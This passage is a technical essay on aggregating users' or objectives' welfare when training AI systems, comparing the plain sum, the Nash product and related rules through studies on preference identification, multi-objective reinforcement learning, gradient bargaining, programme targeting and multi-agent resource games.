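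Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user are enough to recover how widely utilities vary and the complete distribution of users' weights. A developer can calculate any aggregator from that distribution. Their proof breaks the distribution into its moments. Answers to single questions determine the odd moments, such as the mean, but the even moments, such as the variance, require two answers from the same person.

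The theorem assumes an unlimited number of users. In practice, estimating the finer details of the distribution requires many users. If each user makes two comparisons, the number of users in Ge and colleagues' bound grows roughly as d^(3k+2), where d is the number of features and k is the order of the average. With ten features, that is a factor of 10^8 for the variance (k = 2) and 10^14 for the fourth-order average (k = 4), ignoring constants. Asking each user k questions greatly reduces the number of users needed. This matters for the Nash product because a developer who approximates the logarithm from these averages may need several of them, whereas a sum with a penalty for spread needs only the mean and variance.

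A developer can also ask one question and let users say whether their preference is strong. Ge and colleagues show that this identifies the whole distribution too, for almost any definition of "strong", if the developer can also control how far apart the two answers are. For example, when users split evenly between two answers, many report strong preferences in both directions if they are divided, and nobody does if they are indifferent.

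Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, found another solution in offering three answers instead of two. Suppose that a formal answer is worth 3 to half of the users and −3 to the rest, a casual answer is worth the reverse, and a neutral answer is worth 0 to everyone. In a choice between formal and casual, the split is 50–50, as it would be if nobody cared. When the neutral answer is added, the divided users choose it only about 5% of the time, whereas indifferent users would choose it a third of the time.

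They rely on an earlier theorem from econometrics, which recovers the distribution of users' weights from one such choice per user. The theorem requires utilities that are weighted sums of known features, choices with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, and answers whose features vary enough in every direction. The answers a person sees must also be unrelated to that person's tastes. This condition would fail if, for example, a company collected ratings of medical answers mostly from people who were ill.

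In their experiment, practice fell far short of theory. They simulated three types of user, two with exactly opposite tastes, and recorded one choice from each user. A program then sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. With two options, the best model predicted the preferences of the two opposed types correctly 52% and 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With three options, it reached 58% for both. Models trained on much more data, with the true types supplied, reached 76% and 77%. A third option helped, but with one choice per user, most of the gap to these models remained.

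### Where the units and the zero come from

These theorems still depend on a comparison between people, which is built into their assumptions. When Ge and colleagues scale everyone's weights to length 1, a user who cares intensely and a user who hardly cares get scales of the same size. This convention is reasonable, but no user's answers could confirm it.

Chidambaram and colleagues allow some users to have stronger preferences than others. Their model estimates strength from consistency, because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in utility. A careful annotator with mild preferences therefore looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. If a company pays one group's annotators better, and they take more care, the model may estimate that their preferences are stronger, and the plain sum will give them more influence.

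The unknown zero point is a bigger problem for the Nash product. A comparison depends only on the difference between two utilities, so adding the same amount to a person's utility for every answer leaves all of that person's choices unchanged. But it can change which answer the Nash product favors. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 4 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both have a geometric mean of 2. Adding 1 to every utility puts the second answer ahead, at 3.16 against 3, while subtracting 0.5 puts the first ahead, at 1.5 against 1.32. Users would make the same choices in all three cases, so the developer could not find the zero point by collecting more comparisons, gradings or three-way choices.

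In Ge and colleagues' model, an answer whose features are all zero has zero utility for every user. This zero point comes from how the answers are described numerically, and nothing about the users makes it the right one. Two users with opposite weights give every answer opposite utilities, so in a population that includes both, at least one of them always has a utility at or below zero and the Nash product is undefined.

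A developer can get a meaningful zero by offering "no answer" as one of the options and measuring each person's utility from there. Zero then means the same thing for everyone, that the reply was no better or worse than no reply. It also serves as a disagreement point, since a user can always ignore the assistant. But some users would rather have had no reply than a wrong or offensive one. Their utility levels are negative, so the developer still needs one of the repairs.

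## What training does to each rule

Even after a company has chosen its units, zero point and aggregator, the results of the model it trains vary. Suppose one version of an assistant leaves two users at either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, with equal probability, while another always leaves both at 4.

| | Uncertain assistant | Reliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, averaging before or after adding | **10** | 8 |
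| Nash product of the average levels | **25** | 16 |
| Average of the Nash products | 9 | **16** |

With the uncertain assistant, each user's average level is 5, so the product of the averages is 25. But the product is 9 in every outcome, so the average product is 9. A company that uses the Nash product has to decide whether to average before or after multiplying. Under the plain sum, averaging before or after adding gives the same result.

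### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967. In one version, Ana and Ben are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. An impartial planner ranks treating Ana and treating Ben equally. If the planner also follows expected utility theory, tossing a coin to decide who gets the dose is as good as treating either one. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than just treating Ana, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

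A planner who multiplies people's average levels prefers the coin toss, as Diamond does. If treatment is worth 1 and no treatment 0, the coin toss gives each person an average of ½, so the product is ¼, while treating Ana outright gives a product of 0. A planner who averages the products gets 0 in both cases and has no reason to toss the coin.

Each version of the Nash product violates one of Harsanyi's premises. Averaging first respects unanimous preferences between lotteries, but the planner no longer follows expected utility theory. If averaging comes last, the planner does follow it but can override unanimous preferences, as in the earlier example of a gamble that every user preferred.

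Averaging first can leave the planner tossing the coin forever. Suppose Ana wins the toss. The planner can now treat her or toss again, and the reasoning that made a toss better than simply treating her still applies. To stop, the planner has to remember that Ben has already had his chance.

### One run or many

Researchers who train systems on several rewards at once call averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and averaging last "expected scalarised returns". A return is the total reward from one run, called an episode. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when the same user will use the system many times, because gains in one episode can make up for losses in another. In its example, one policy earns on average 50% more than another on both objectives, but its combined score is zero in every episode. According to *A Practical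 Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the two criteria can lead to significantly different policies.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes thousands of videos, and cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment only once. They add a third approach, applying the aggregator at every step and adding up the results. All three approaches give the same result when the aggregator is a weighted sum.

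Their main example shows why one timescale may not be enough. Three workers must cover three tasks every day for a month. The most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to a dose of about 17.5 a day, and the others to 28 or 56. In their formulas, harm rises steeply around 25 a day and 400 a month. If the most skilled worker always does this task, nobody's usual dose exceeds 25 a day, but that worker reaches about 525 in the month. Sharing the task lowers the monthly dose but puts a colleague above 25 on some days. Similarly, a user can be harmed by one terrible reply or by a long run of mediocre ones.

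Developers can choose between these criteria without noticing. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a developer who writes a product of welfares into the reward for each answer has chosen to multiply first and average afterwards. *GTAlign* does this with the user's welfare and the model's own.

Each request comes from only one group, so the company with groups A, B and C has to estimate each group's average level and multiply the averages, instead of multiplying levels answer by answer. Small samples make this difficult. If the assistant handles 2 in 20 of group A's requests well, a batch of ten requests from that group has a 35% chance of containing no successes. The estimated level u is then zero and the updated weight, 1/u, is undefined, so the company needs averages over many batches.

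### An algorithm that remembers

Fan and colleagues calculate the product for each episode and then average over episodes, because they don't want to count a system as fair if it is unfair in every episode and evens out only over many. The best choice therefore depends on the rewards users have already received in the episode. Suppose one user has 9 points and another has 1, and the system can give either user one more. Giving it to the second user raises the product from 9 to 18, while giving it to the first raises it only to 10. Under the plain sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the system can ignore them.

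In their starkest example, one of n users gets a point at random. The system then gives a point to everyone except one user of its choice. If it has a record of who got the first point, it leaves that user out, and everyone ends with 1. If it can use only the current state, which is the same whoever got the first point, it leaves out the right user one time in n. Otherwise, someone ends with 0, so the product is 0. With ten users, the average product is 0.1 instead of 1.

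Their algorithm adapts Q-learning, in which the system keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number per entry. Fan and colleagues store one number per user. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It adds each action's expected future rewards to the rewards so far, and takes the action with the highest product of totals. Occasionally it takes a random action, to explore.
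2. It observes each user's reward and the new situation.
3. In the new situation, it finds the action whose expected future rewards have the highest product on their own.
4. It moves the table entry for the action it took part of the way towards the observed rewards plus those future rewards, which count slightly less because they come later.
5. It adds the observed rewards to the running totals.

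The system uses the past in step 1 but not in step 3. The table therefore estimates what users would get if the system stopped using the past after its next action. Fan and colleagues treat these estimates as a lower bound on what is achievable and don't claim that the algorithm finds the best policy.

No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average product in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a learning problem in which items arrive one at a time and each action gives the current item to one user. A planner who instead multiplies average levels can compute the best randomised policy efficiently.

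Fan and colleagues also give a proof that the table settles to fixed values, but one step fails as written. It requires that a small change in the table always leads to a small change in the next update. Suppose two actions have expected future rewards of (10, 1) and (1, 10), which have equal products. A change of 0.001 can then switch the system from one action to the other, which changes each number used in the update by 9. The algorithm may still settle in practice, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

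The researchers tested the algorithm in two small simulated worlds. In one, a taxi carried passengers on several routes, and each route was a component. The algorithm achieved the highest Nash product of the methods tested and the second-highest total. A weighted sum achieved the highest total but the lowest product, even though the researchers had searched for the weights that gave the best product. Under the weighted sum, the taxi kept to the easiest routes, and no weights made it serve every route. Learning took longer when there were more routes.

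In the other world, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When trained on a weighted sum, it largely ignored the swords. When the reward for swords was raised to 50, it gathered swords and ignored the gems. The agent trained on the Nash product gathered a similar mix in both cases. These worlds were small enough for the agent's value estimates to fit in a table, and Fan and colleagues left the extension to neural networks for later work.

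### Options that no weighted sum selects

The taxi's weighted sums failed for a geometric reason. Suppose a company can deploy one of three models, which give two users levels of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). If the first user has weight w and the second 1 − w, the models score 1 + 9w, 10 − 9w and 5. One of the first two always scores at least 5.5, so no weights select the balanced third model, even though switching from it to either of the others would make one user worse off.

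The balanced model lies in a dent in the Pareto front. On a graph of the two users' levels, options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, so whatever the weights, another model has a higher sum. Options with the same Nash product lie on a curve that bends into the dent, so the balanced model can have the highest product. Its Nash product is 25, compared with 10 for each of the others.

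If a dent is deep enough, even maximizing the product won't select the balanced model. If that model gave each user only 3, its product would be 9, which is too low to win. A company with an ε of 2 would still choose it.

The dent matters less if the company can send each request to a randomly chosen model. Using the two extreme models equally often gives each user an average of 5.5, compared with 5 from the balanced model. A company that multiplies the users' average levels should mix the extremes, while one that averages the products should keep the balanced model. A weighted sum still never ranks the mixture above both extremes, just as fixed weights led to all-or-nothing divisions of training effort.

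When there are only a few models to choose from, a small change in ε can also switch the company's choice to a very different model. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) address this sensitivity in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* by training a small portfolio of policies. For every ε of zero or more, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best. Decision-makers can then compare actual policies before they commit to an ε.

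### Learning from several parties

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the system observes every user's reward directly, but a developer who trains on human feedback has to infer the rewards from comparisons. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) infer them separately for each party, meaning a person or group whose comparisons are labelled as theirs.

In this method, the developer first fits a reward function for each party, assuming that all parties judge answers by the same few underlying features but weight them differently. Comparisons from all parties help to identify those features. The developer then works out how far each party's true rewards could plausibly be from the estimates, and scores every policy using the least favourable plausible rewards. If one answer is worth 6 give or take 3, and another 5 give or take 0.5, the second scores higher, because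 its lowest plausible value is 4.5 and the first's is 3. Finally, the developer selects the policy with the best cautious score under the plain sum, the Nash product or maximin.

With high probability, the selected policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of measured features and r the number of underlying ones. The guarantee can fail with probability δ. C* is larger when the comparisons are less informative about the answers the best policy would give. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons.

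Sharing features helps only if there are many parties. With 1,000 measured features, 3 underlying ones, 1,000 parties and a δ of 5%, the expression in round brackets is about 81, compared with about 1,000 for fitting each party separately. With only ten parties, the expression is about 6,200, so sharing doesn't improve the guarantee.

The formula is the same for all three aggregators, but they may not be equally easy to learn in practice, because the best policy depends on the aggregator and so C* can differ. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep each party's average well above zero. They acknowledge that this constant, like the offsets used to repair the Nash product, can change which policy is best.

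*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks much more discouraging for the product, though much of the growth in its bound comes from the product's scale. With n people and episodes of H steps, the bound on the shortfall grows roughly as H^(n+1), and the paper proves that exponential growth in n is unavoidable. The product itself can reach H^n if each person can earn up to H. Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean, which stays on the scale of a single person's reward.

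An example with two equally large parties illustrates the approach. One party values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three answers. With a separate reward for each party, the Nash product and maximin both select B, while the plain sum ranks all three equally.

This result depends on having a single prompt. Zhong and colleagues average over prompts before applying the aggregator, so if two equally common prompts offer the same values, giving answer A to one and C to the other also gives each party an average of ½. If B were worth only 0.4, this would score higher than B under both the Nash product and maximin. A developer who wants a compromise on every prompt has to apply the aggregator to each prompt before averaging.

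In simulations with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues' method came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party separately or pooling the data. Adding data did not close the gap for the pooled methods. But the simulated parties shared a few underlying features, as the method assumes, and reported their preferences honestly. The paper cites later work showing that parties can gain from misreporting.

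### Multiplying chances of success

Many developers who have separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness simply add the rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward first:

score = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the answer's reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the scores multiplies these probabilities. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, their product is the probability that the answer is good enough on both.

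Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher under the product.

This also gives the Nash product a usable zero, because a probability, unlike a raw reward, can't be negative. A small rise in a quality's reward is weighted by 1 − p, where p is its current chance of success. In the unbalanced answer, the weaker quality therefore has 55 times the weight of the stronger one. The weight can never exceed 1, which limits the influence of a very bad score, much as the straight-line repair does. The priorities now depend on the reference answers, because a lower reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness easier to satisfy and shifts training towards harmlessness.

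Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on both qualities. They compared their method with the best of nine weighted sums and counted an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. Their method succeeded more often, and its answers were more balanced. The test rewards balance, so it suits their objective better than a sum. Part of the gain came from something other than the aggregation. Even with one reward, the transformation reduced the model's incentive to exploit flaws in the reward model, such as its bias toward lists. When the trained model stayed close to the original, it had little room to exploit those flaws, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in that case mainly to the aggregation.

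The usual penalty for moving away from the original model creates another gap between formula and result. If training succeeds perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to

original probability × product^(1/γ)

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the balanced answer 10% of the time and the unbalanced one 90% of the time. With a γ of 1, training raises the balanced answer's share to only 17%. With a γ of 0.1, it becomes 98%. A developer can therefore choose the product, optimise it perfectly and still deploy a model that usually gives the answer with the lower product.

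### Normalised rewards

Developers often normalise rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Subtracting an average for each prompt doesn't change how the objective ranks answers. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found no improvement from centring the rewards without the log-sigmoid step. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the weights.

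If a developer divides each component by its own standard deviation before adding, a component that varies a tenth as much counts ten times as much per point. For scores that are either pass or fail, the weight depends on the pass rate:

| Share of answers that pass | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1/level | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Weight of 1/standard deviation | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

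Normalising gives equal weight to a component that nearly always passes and one that nearly always fails. For example, as formatting errors become rarer, each one counts more.

Developers can also normalise after adding the components. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 with a method that samples several answers to each question and normalises their total rewards together. This doesn't change how the components trade off within a question, but it gives more weight to questions where the rewards vary little. Suppose the three-plan company uses this method with a reward of 1 for each handled request, and that all requests from a group are equally hard. Group A then starts with a weight of 3.3 and group C with 2, but C's weight rises once the assistant handles more than half of its requests. Summing the weighted gains from a pass rate of 0 to p gives 2 arcsin √p for each group, so plan P scores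 4.04, Q 3.55 and T 3.34. The plans rank in the same order as under the plain sum, despite A's larger starting weight.

### Bargaining over each update

A developer can also combine the components' gradients. A component's gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the model improves that component fastest, and its length is the rate of improvement. With a weighted sum, the developer multiplies each gradient by its component's weight and adds the results, so a component with a long gradient can dominate the update.

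*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each update as a Nash bargain between tasks. Each task's gain is its predicted improvement from the update, and the disagreement point is leaving the model unchanged. Among updates of a fixed size, the paper's method, Nash-MTL, selects the one with the largest product of gains. This update weights each task's gradient by one over that task's gain, so a task that gains little from the others' gradients gets a larger weight.

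This differs from maximising the Nash product of the tasks' levels. Suppose A's gradient has length 1, C's has length 10, and neither task helps or hurts the other.

| | C's gain for each point A gains, with A at 2 and C at 10 | C's gain for each point A gains, with A at 10 and C at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 100 |
| Nash product of levels | 20 | 500 |
| Nash-MTL | 10 | 10 |

Nash-MTL keeps tasks with large gradients from overwhelming the others, but it divides the gains without regard to which task is worse off. Each update must also help every task, so training can stop once no such update exists, even if A is far behind and a small loss to C would help A greatly. Navon and colleagues prove convergence to such a point under certain assumptions, but the point reached depends on where training starts.

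On a test of predicting eleven molecular properties, Nash-MTL's average error was 62% higher than that of separate models. The error was 178% higher with the plain sum and 78% higher with the sum of the losses' logarithms, a simpler way to remove the effect of units. In a simulated world with ten robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for a basic shared model and 90% for separate models. Nash-MTL took more than five times as long per episode as the basic model, but updating the weights only every hundred steps removed most of the extra time and still gave an 87% success rate.

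A developer who wants fairness can go wrong by minimising the sum of the logarithms of losses. This is equivalent to minimising the product of the losses, which favours tasks that already do well and so have low losses. For example, losses of 0.1 and 0.9 have a product of 0.09, which is lower than the 0.25 for two losses of 0.5. To give priority to the task that is behind, the developer has to maximise a product of performance levels instead.

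*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the same bargain to merging the expert modules inside a single model. The players are parts of the software, so the Nash product is only a way of combining them.

### A constraint in place of a weight

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues argue in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026) that any single welfare score hides who is falling behind. They maximise the plain sum subject to a limit on inequality. During training, a penalty on inequality grows while inequality is above the limit, so the developer doesn't have to set a weight in advance.

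Nguyen and colleagues' measure of inequality has a serious flaw. It records how far each agent is above or below a band around the average, then measures how unevenly those distances are spread. If four agents are at 9, 1, 9 and 1 and the band runs from 4 to 6, each is 3 points outside it, so the measure is zero. Moving four points from one of the 9s to one of the 1s brings both to 5 but raises the measure to 3. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, which they say the measure satisfies. A constraint on the lowest level would avoid the problem.

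### Do tuned sums do as well?

Navon and colleagues compared their method with an equally weighted sum. Critics of special optimisers think such comparisons are too easy. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that the plain sum matched or beat special optimisers once they added standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting. They suggest that many special optimisers help partly because they have the same effect as those techniques.

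*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion in a large study of language and vision tasks. Weighted sums with suitable weights matched the special methods, and the paper attributes some earlier claims to poorly tuned baselines. But finding the weights took a grid search, with a model trained for each combination, and this soon requires too much compute as the number of components grows.

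The main theoretical reply is *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), which proves that weighted sums generally can't reach the whole Pareto front and tend to miss its balanced points. The proof concerns linear models too small to fit every task at once. A large network may have room to do well on all its tasks, which would reduce the trade-off between them, so the theorem is compatible with the experiments.

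More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums can miss parts of the front but cites many experiments in which they did as well as the alternatives. It also proposes a way to find good weights in a single training run. In *GCond* (2025), no method tested was best on every measure. A new gradient method had the lowest error at reconstructing brain scans (0.070, against 0.079 for the baseline) but scored slightly lower at detecting bleeding (0.980 against 0.982).

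Other researchers cite conflicts between gradients as evidence against sums. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a conflict rate of 53.8% between writing a report and meeting clinical constraints, and attributes this to fixed weights. But conflict alone is weak evidence, because any system that has reached a real trade-off will show it. At the best point for a weighted sum of two tasks, the weighted gradients cancel exactly, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero.

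Resolving conflicts between gradients can also change the objective. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) splits a summed reward into its components and uses priorities to decide how to remove these conflicts. If an update leaves out the part of a lower-priority component's gradient that would set back a higher-priority component, a large gain in the former can no longer offset a small loss in the latter. Training then follows something closer to a ranking of the components than the plain sum the developer may have written.

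A developer who uses only weighted sums still needs another aggregator to tune them, because a grid search requires a single score to pick the best trained model. If that score is the Nash product of the final levels, the developer is using the weighted sum to maximise the Nash product. Fan and colleagues tuned their weighted sums this way, but it failed in the taxi world because none of the weights they tried produced a model that served every route.

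## Experiments that change the aggregator

Few researchers have changed the aggregator while keeping data and candidate systems the same. In the studies that come closest, changing the aggregator sometimes gave the worst-off component almost fifty times as much and sometimes made no measurable difference. Most of these researchers applied the aggregator only after training, to score finished systems or choose one from a list.

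### Those most in need and those who gain most

Suppose a job-training programme has one free place and two applicants. The first is badly off and would gain 1 point, while the second is better off and would gain 3. A planner who adds the points gives the place to the second. A planner with equity weights gives it to the first only if the first's weight is more than three times the second's.

Many programmes skip this comparison and serve the people predicted to fare worst without help. This is called risk-based targeting, and agencies use it to allocate homelessness services and identify pupils who may fall behind. It needs only records of how people fare without the programme, whereas targeting by gain also requires predicting how each person would fare with it.

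Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared the two approaches in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for very poor families in India, job training for Americans, a licorice gargle against sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small classes in Tennessee kindergartens.

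Nobody can observe an individual's gain, because each person in a trial either gets the treatment or doesn't. Sharma and Wilder estimate it by first training a model to predict everyone's outcome with and without treatment. They then correct the prediction for the arm of the trial each person was in, by adding the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the chance of being in that arm. Suppose half of the applicants get job training, and the model predicts that one woman will earn $5,000 with it and $4,000 without. If she gets the training and earns $6,000, her corrected outcome with training is 5,000 + 1,000/0.5, or $7,000, and her estimated gain is $3,000. These estimates can be right on average but very wrong about any one person.

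Sharma and Wilder scored both approaches under equal weights, under weights that rise with risk, and under Nash welfare, another name for the Nash product. (For Nash welfare, they averaged the logarithms of people's outcomes, after scaling the outcomes up to a minimum of 1.) The risk weights are proportional to

e^(α × risk percentile)

where the percentile runs from 0 for the person at lowest risk to 1 for the person at highest risk. At α = 3, someone at the 75th percentile has 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th, and the person at highest risk has 20 times the weight of the person at lowest risk.

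Planners often have to work with ordinary records instead of trial data, and those records can mislead them about who benefits. To imitate this, Sharma and Wilder removed the treated people with the largest estimated gains and the untreated people with the smallest. Removing more people made the remaining data more biased.

They ran two versions of the comparison. In the first, they simulated accurate estimates of gain by letting the planner see how each person's case turned out. With no data removed, targeting by gain produced significantly more total benefit in all five trials. It also did better in all five when people at the 75th risk percentile had twice the weight of people at the 25th. Under Nash welfare, risk-based targeting did better only in the Indian trial, and only when the data were badly biased.

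In the second version, the planner has to predict gains from people's characteristics, as a real planner would. The table shows the smallest ratio of the 75th risk percentile's weight to the 25th's at which risk-based targeting does better. A 1 means it did at least as well even with equal weights, and "none" means no ratio below 100 was enough.

| Trial | People | Accurate, 10% removed | Accurate, 40% removed | Realistic, 10% removed | Realistic, 40% removed |
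|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to poor families | 796 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job training | 722 | 26 | 1.6 | none | none |
| Licorice gargle | 236 | 55 | 7.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Acupuncture | 401 | 43 | 18 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Small classes | 3,712 | none | none | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that when targeting by gain works at all, a planner needs fairly extreme weights to justify targeting by risk. Except where equal weights were enough, the required ratio was usually at least 4.5. If the person at the 75th risk percentile has half the income of the person at the 25th, a ratio of 4.5 corresponds to an ε of about 2.2, and a ratio of 26 to about 4.7. The Nash product's ε of 1 would give a ratio of only 2.

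The results with accurate estimates probably exaggerate the advantage of targeting by gain. Sharma and Wilder used each person's observed outcome twice, once to decide whom to treat and again to score the decision. If job training raised everyone's income by exactly $1,000, the estimated gains would still differ, because some people are lucky and others aren't. The woman in the example would have an estimated gain of $3,000, so the planner would choose her and then count $3,000 as the benefit. Targeting by gain would seem to work very well, even though training anyone else would have raised income by the same $1,000.

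The realistic version doesn't have this problem, and its results are much less clear. Targeting by gain did significantly better than targeting by risk only in the class-size trial, and only when the data were unbiased or nearly so. That trial had more than four times as many people as the next largest, which fits Sharma and Wilder's view that planners' main problem is having too little data to predict who will benefit. The job-training results are erratic. Equal weights were enough for risk-based targeting when 25% or 30% of the data was missing, but no weights were enough at 20% or 35%.

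A planner with unequal weights can rank people by weight times expected gain, which accounts for both need and benefit. So the experiment shows that steep weights are a poor reason to ignore gains, but it doesn't show that the weights are unimportant.

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues had already studied the same question for a cash-transfer programme in Kenya. They concluded that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was generally unattractive, even for a planner who strongly favoured redistribution. Both studies evaluate a programme by its effects on people's outcomes. Someone who thinks the worst-off are owed help even when it does them little good could accept the results and still target by risk.

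### Eaters and cleaners

The aggregator made a much larger difference in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which simulated small groups of reinforcement learning agents learning to live off a shared resource. In a game called Clean Up, an agent earns one point for each apple it eats. Apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns no points. A group can therefore eat many apples while some of its members do all the cleaning and get none.

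Each agent learns for itself, and most versions add a term to its objective that depends on how the others are doing. This term can make an agent value the others' success or dislike being ahead or behind. In earlier work, agents received the others' true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues also built agents that estimate these rewards by applying a model of their own rewards to what the others do.

With five agents, this gave 108 candidate settings. Mohamed and colleagues ran each setting three times and chose one by the group's total return and one by its Nash welfare, here roughly the geometric mean of the agents' average returns, with 1 first added to each return. They subtracted the standard deviation across runs from each setting's score to avoid rewarding a single lucky run. They then retrained the chosen settings from scratch in eight new runs.

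| Agents | Rule | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total | 1,010 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | Nash welfare | 768 | 246 | 173 |
| 5 | Total | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| 5 | Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| 7 | Total | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
| 7 | Nash welfare | 1,953 | 199 | 34 |

(The first row for seven agents shows the setting that gathered the most apples in the new runs.)

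With five agents, the group chosen by Nash welfare collected 4% fewer apples than the group chosen by total, but its poorest agent's return was 252 instead of 5. The two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning in the group chosen by total and 51% in the group chosen by Nash welfare, compared with 40% under an equal split. Returns in the Nash welfare group were nearly equal, so its Nash welfare was almost the same as its average return.

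The 4% understates how much fairness usually reduced the harvest. The Nash choice gathered 24% fewer apples with three agents and 25% fewer with seven. Even with five agents, it gathered 12% fewer than another setting, which collected 1,530 apples in the new runs but left its poorest agent with none. Mohamed and colleagues had passed over that setting because it did worse in the three runs they used to choose.

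Three runs are a small sample for choosing a setting. For one type of agent, choosing by total and choosing by Nash welfare led to different settings, and each setting then scored higher on the other rule's measure. Agents using the setting chosen by total gathered 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65, while those using the setting chosen by Nash welfare gathered 1,710 with a Nash welfare of 61. The results varied so much between runs that neither difference means much.

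The two rules agreed more often than they appear to in the table. When Mohamed and colleagues tuned one type of agent at a time, both rules led to the same setting for 16 of the 21 types in the five-agent game. The large differences appeared when they compared types with one another. Choosing by total favoured agents that saw the others' true rewards, which produced more but split into eaters and cleaners. With five agents, the Nash choice was an inequality-averse type that also accounts for what the others are about to earn, so it doesn't treat an agent that is cleaning as poor when apples are about to grow.

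None of these agents learned from the group's Nash welfare, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they had. Its setup is closest to a company training many versions of an assistant and using a single score to decide which to release.

### Equal shares of less

Choosing by Nash welfare had a less attractive result in another of the games, Commons Harvest. Seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples are still growing nearby, so if an agent eats every apple in a patch, none grow back. An agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits.

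When the setting was chosen by total, one type of agent gathered 271 apples, but the poorest agent got almost none. When it was chosen by Nash welfare, the same type gathered 209, and the poorest agent got 27. Ordinary selfish agents gathered 211, with 28 for the poorest, so selecting by Nash welfare had in effect removed the agents' concern for one another. Mohamed and colleagues call this the failure mode of the metric, because the agents became more equal by producing less.

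Whether it is a failure depends on one's view of the sum. The game lasts 1,000 steps, and the selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 on average, so they stripped the map almost immediately. But they all took part, and each got some apples. The most productive type of agent ate its apples at step 349 on average and gathered 744 in total, three and a half times as many as the selfish agents. The poorest agent got about 3 of those, and Nash welfare was slightly lower than for the selfish agents, at 26.5 against 30.1.

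Someone who uses the Nash product because they think everyone should have a reasonable amount can accept that ranking. But a high Nash score is not evidence that the agents learned to cooperate. The highest score in the game, 42, belonged to agents that ignored one another and differed from the ordinary selfish agents only in the scale of their own reward.

A third game, Escape Room, shows that fairness can lower the total partly because agents coordinate poorly. Three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each, for a total of 17. The group chosen by total reached 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time and averaged −1.

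Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a record of how well each had done in earlier episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that was ahead. The group chosen by Nash welfare used this record. Its total fell to 13.1, but its poorest agent averaged +1.3, and its Nash welfare was 7.5 instead of 7.0. The Nash welfare scores depend on the 5 points that they added to every return to avoid negative levels. If they had added 15, the group with fixed roles would have scored higher.

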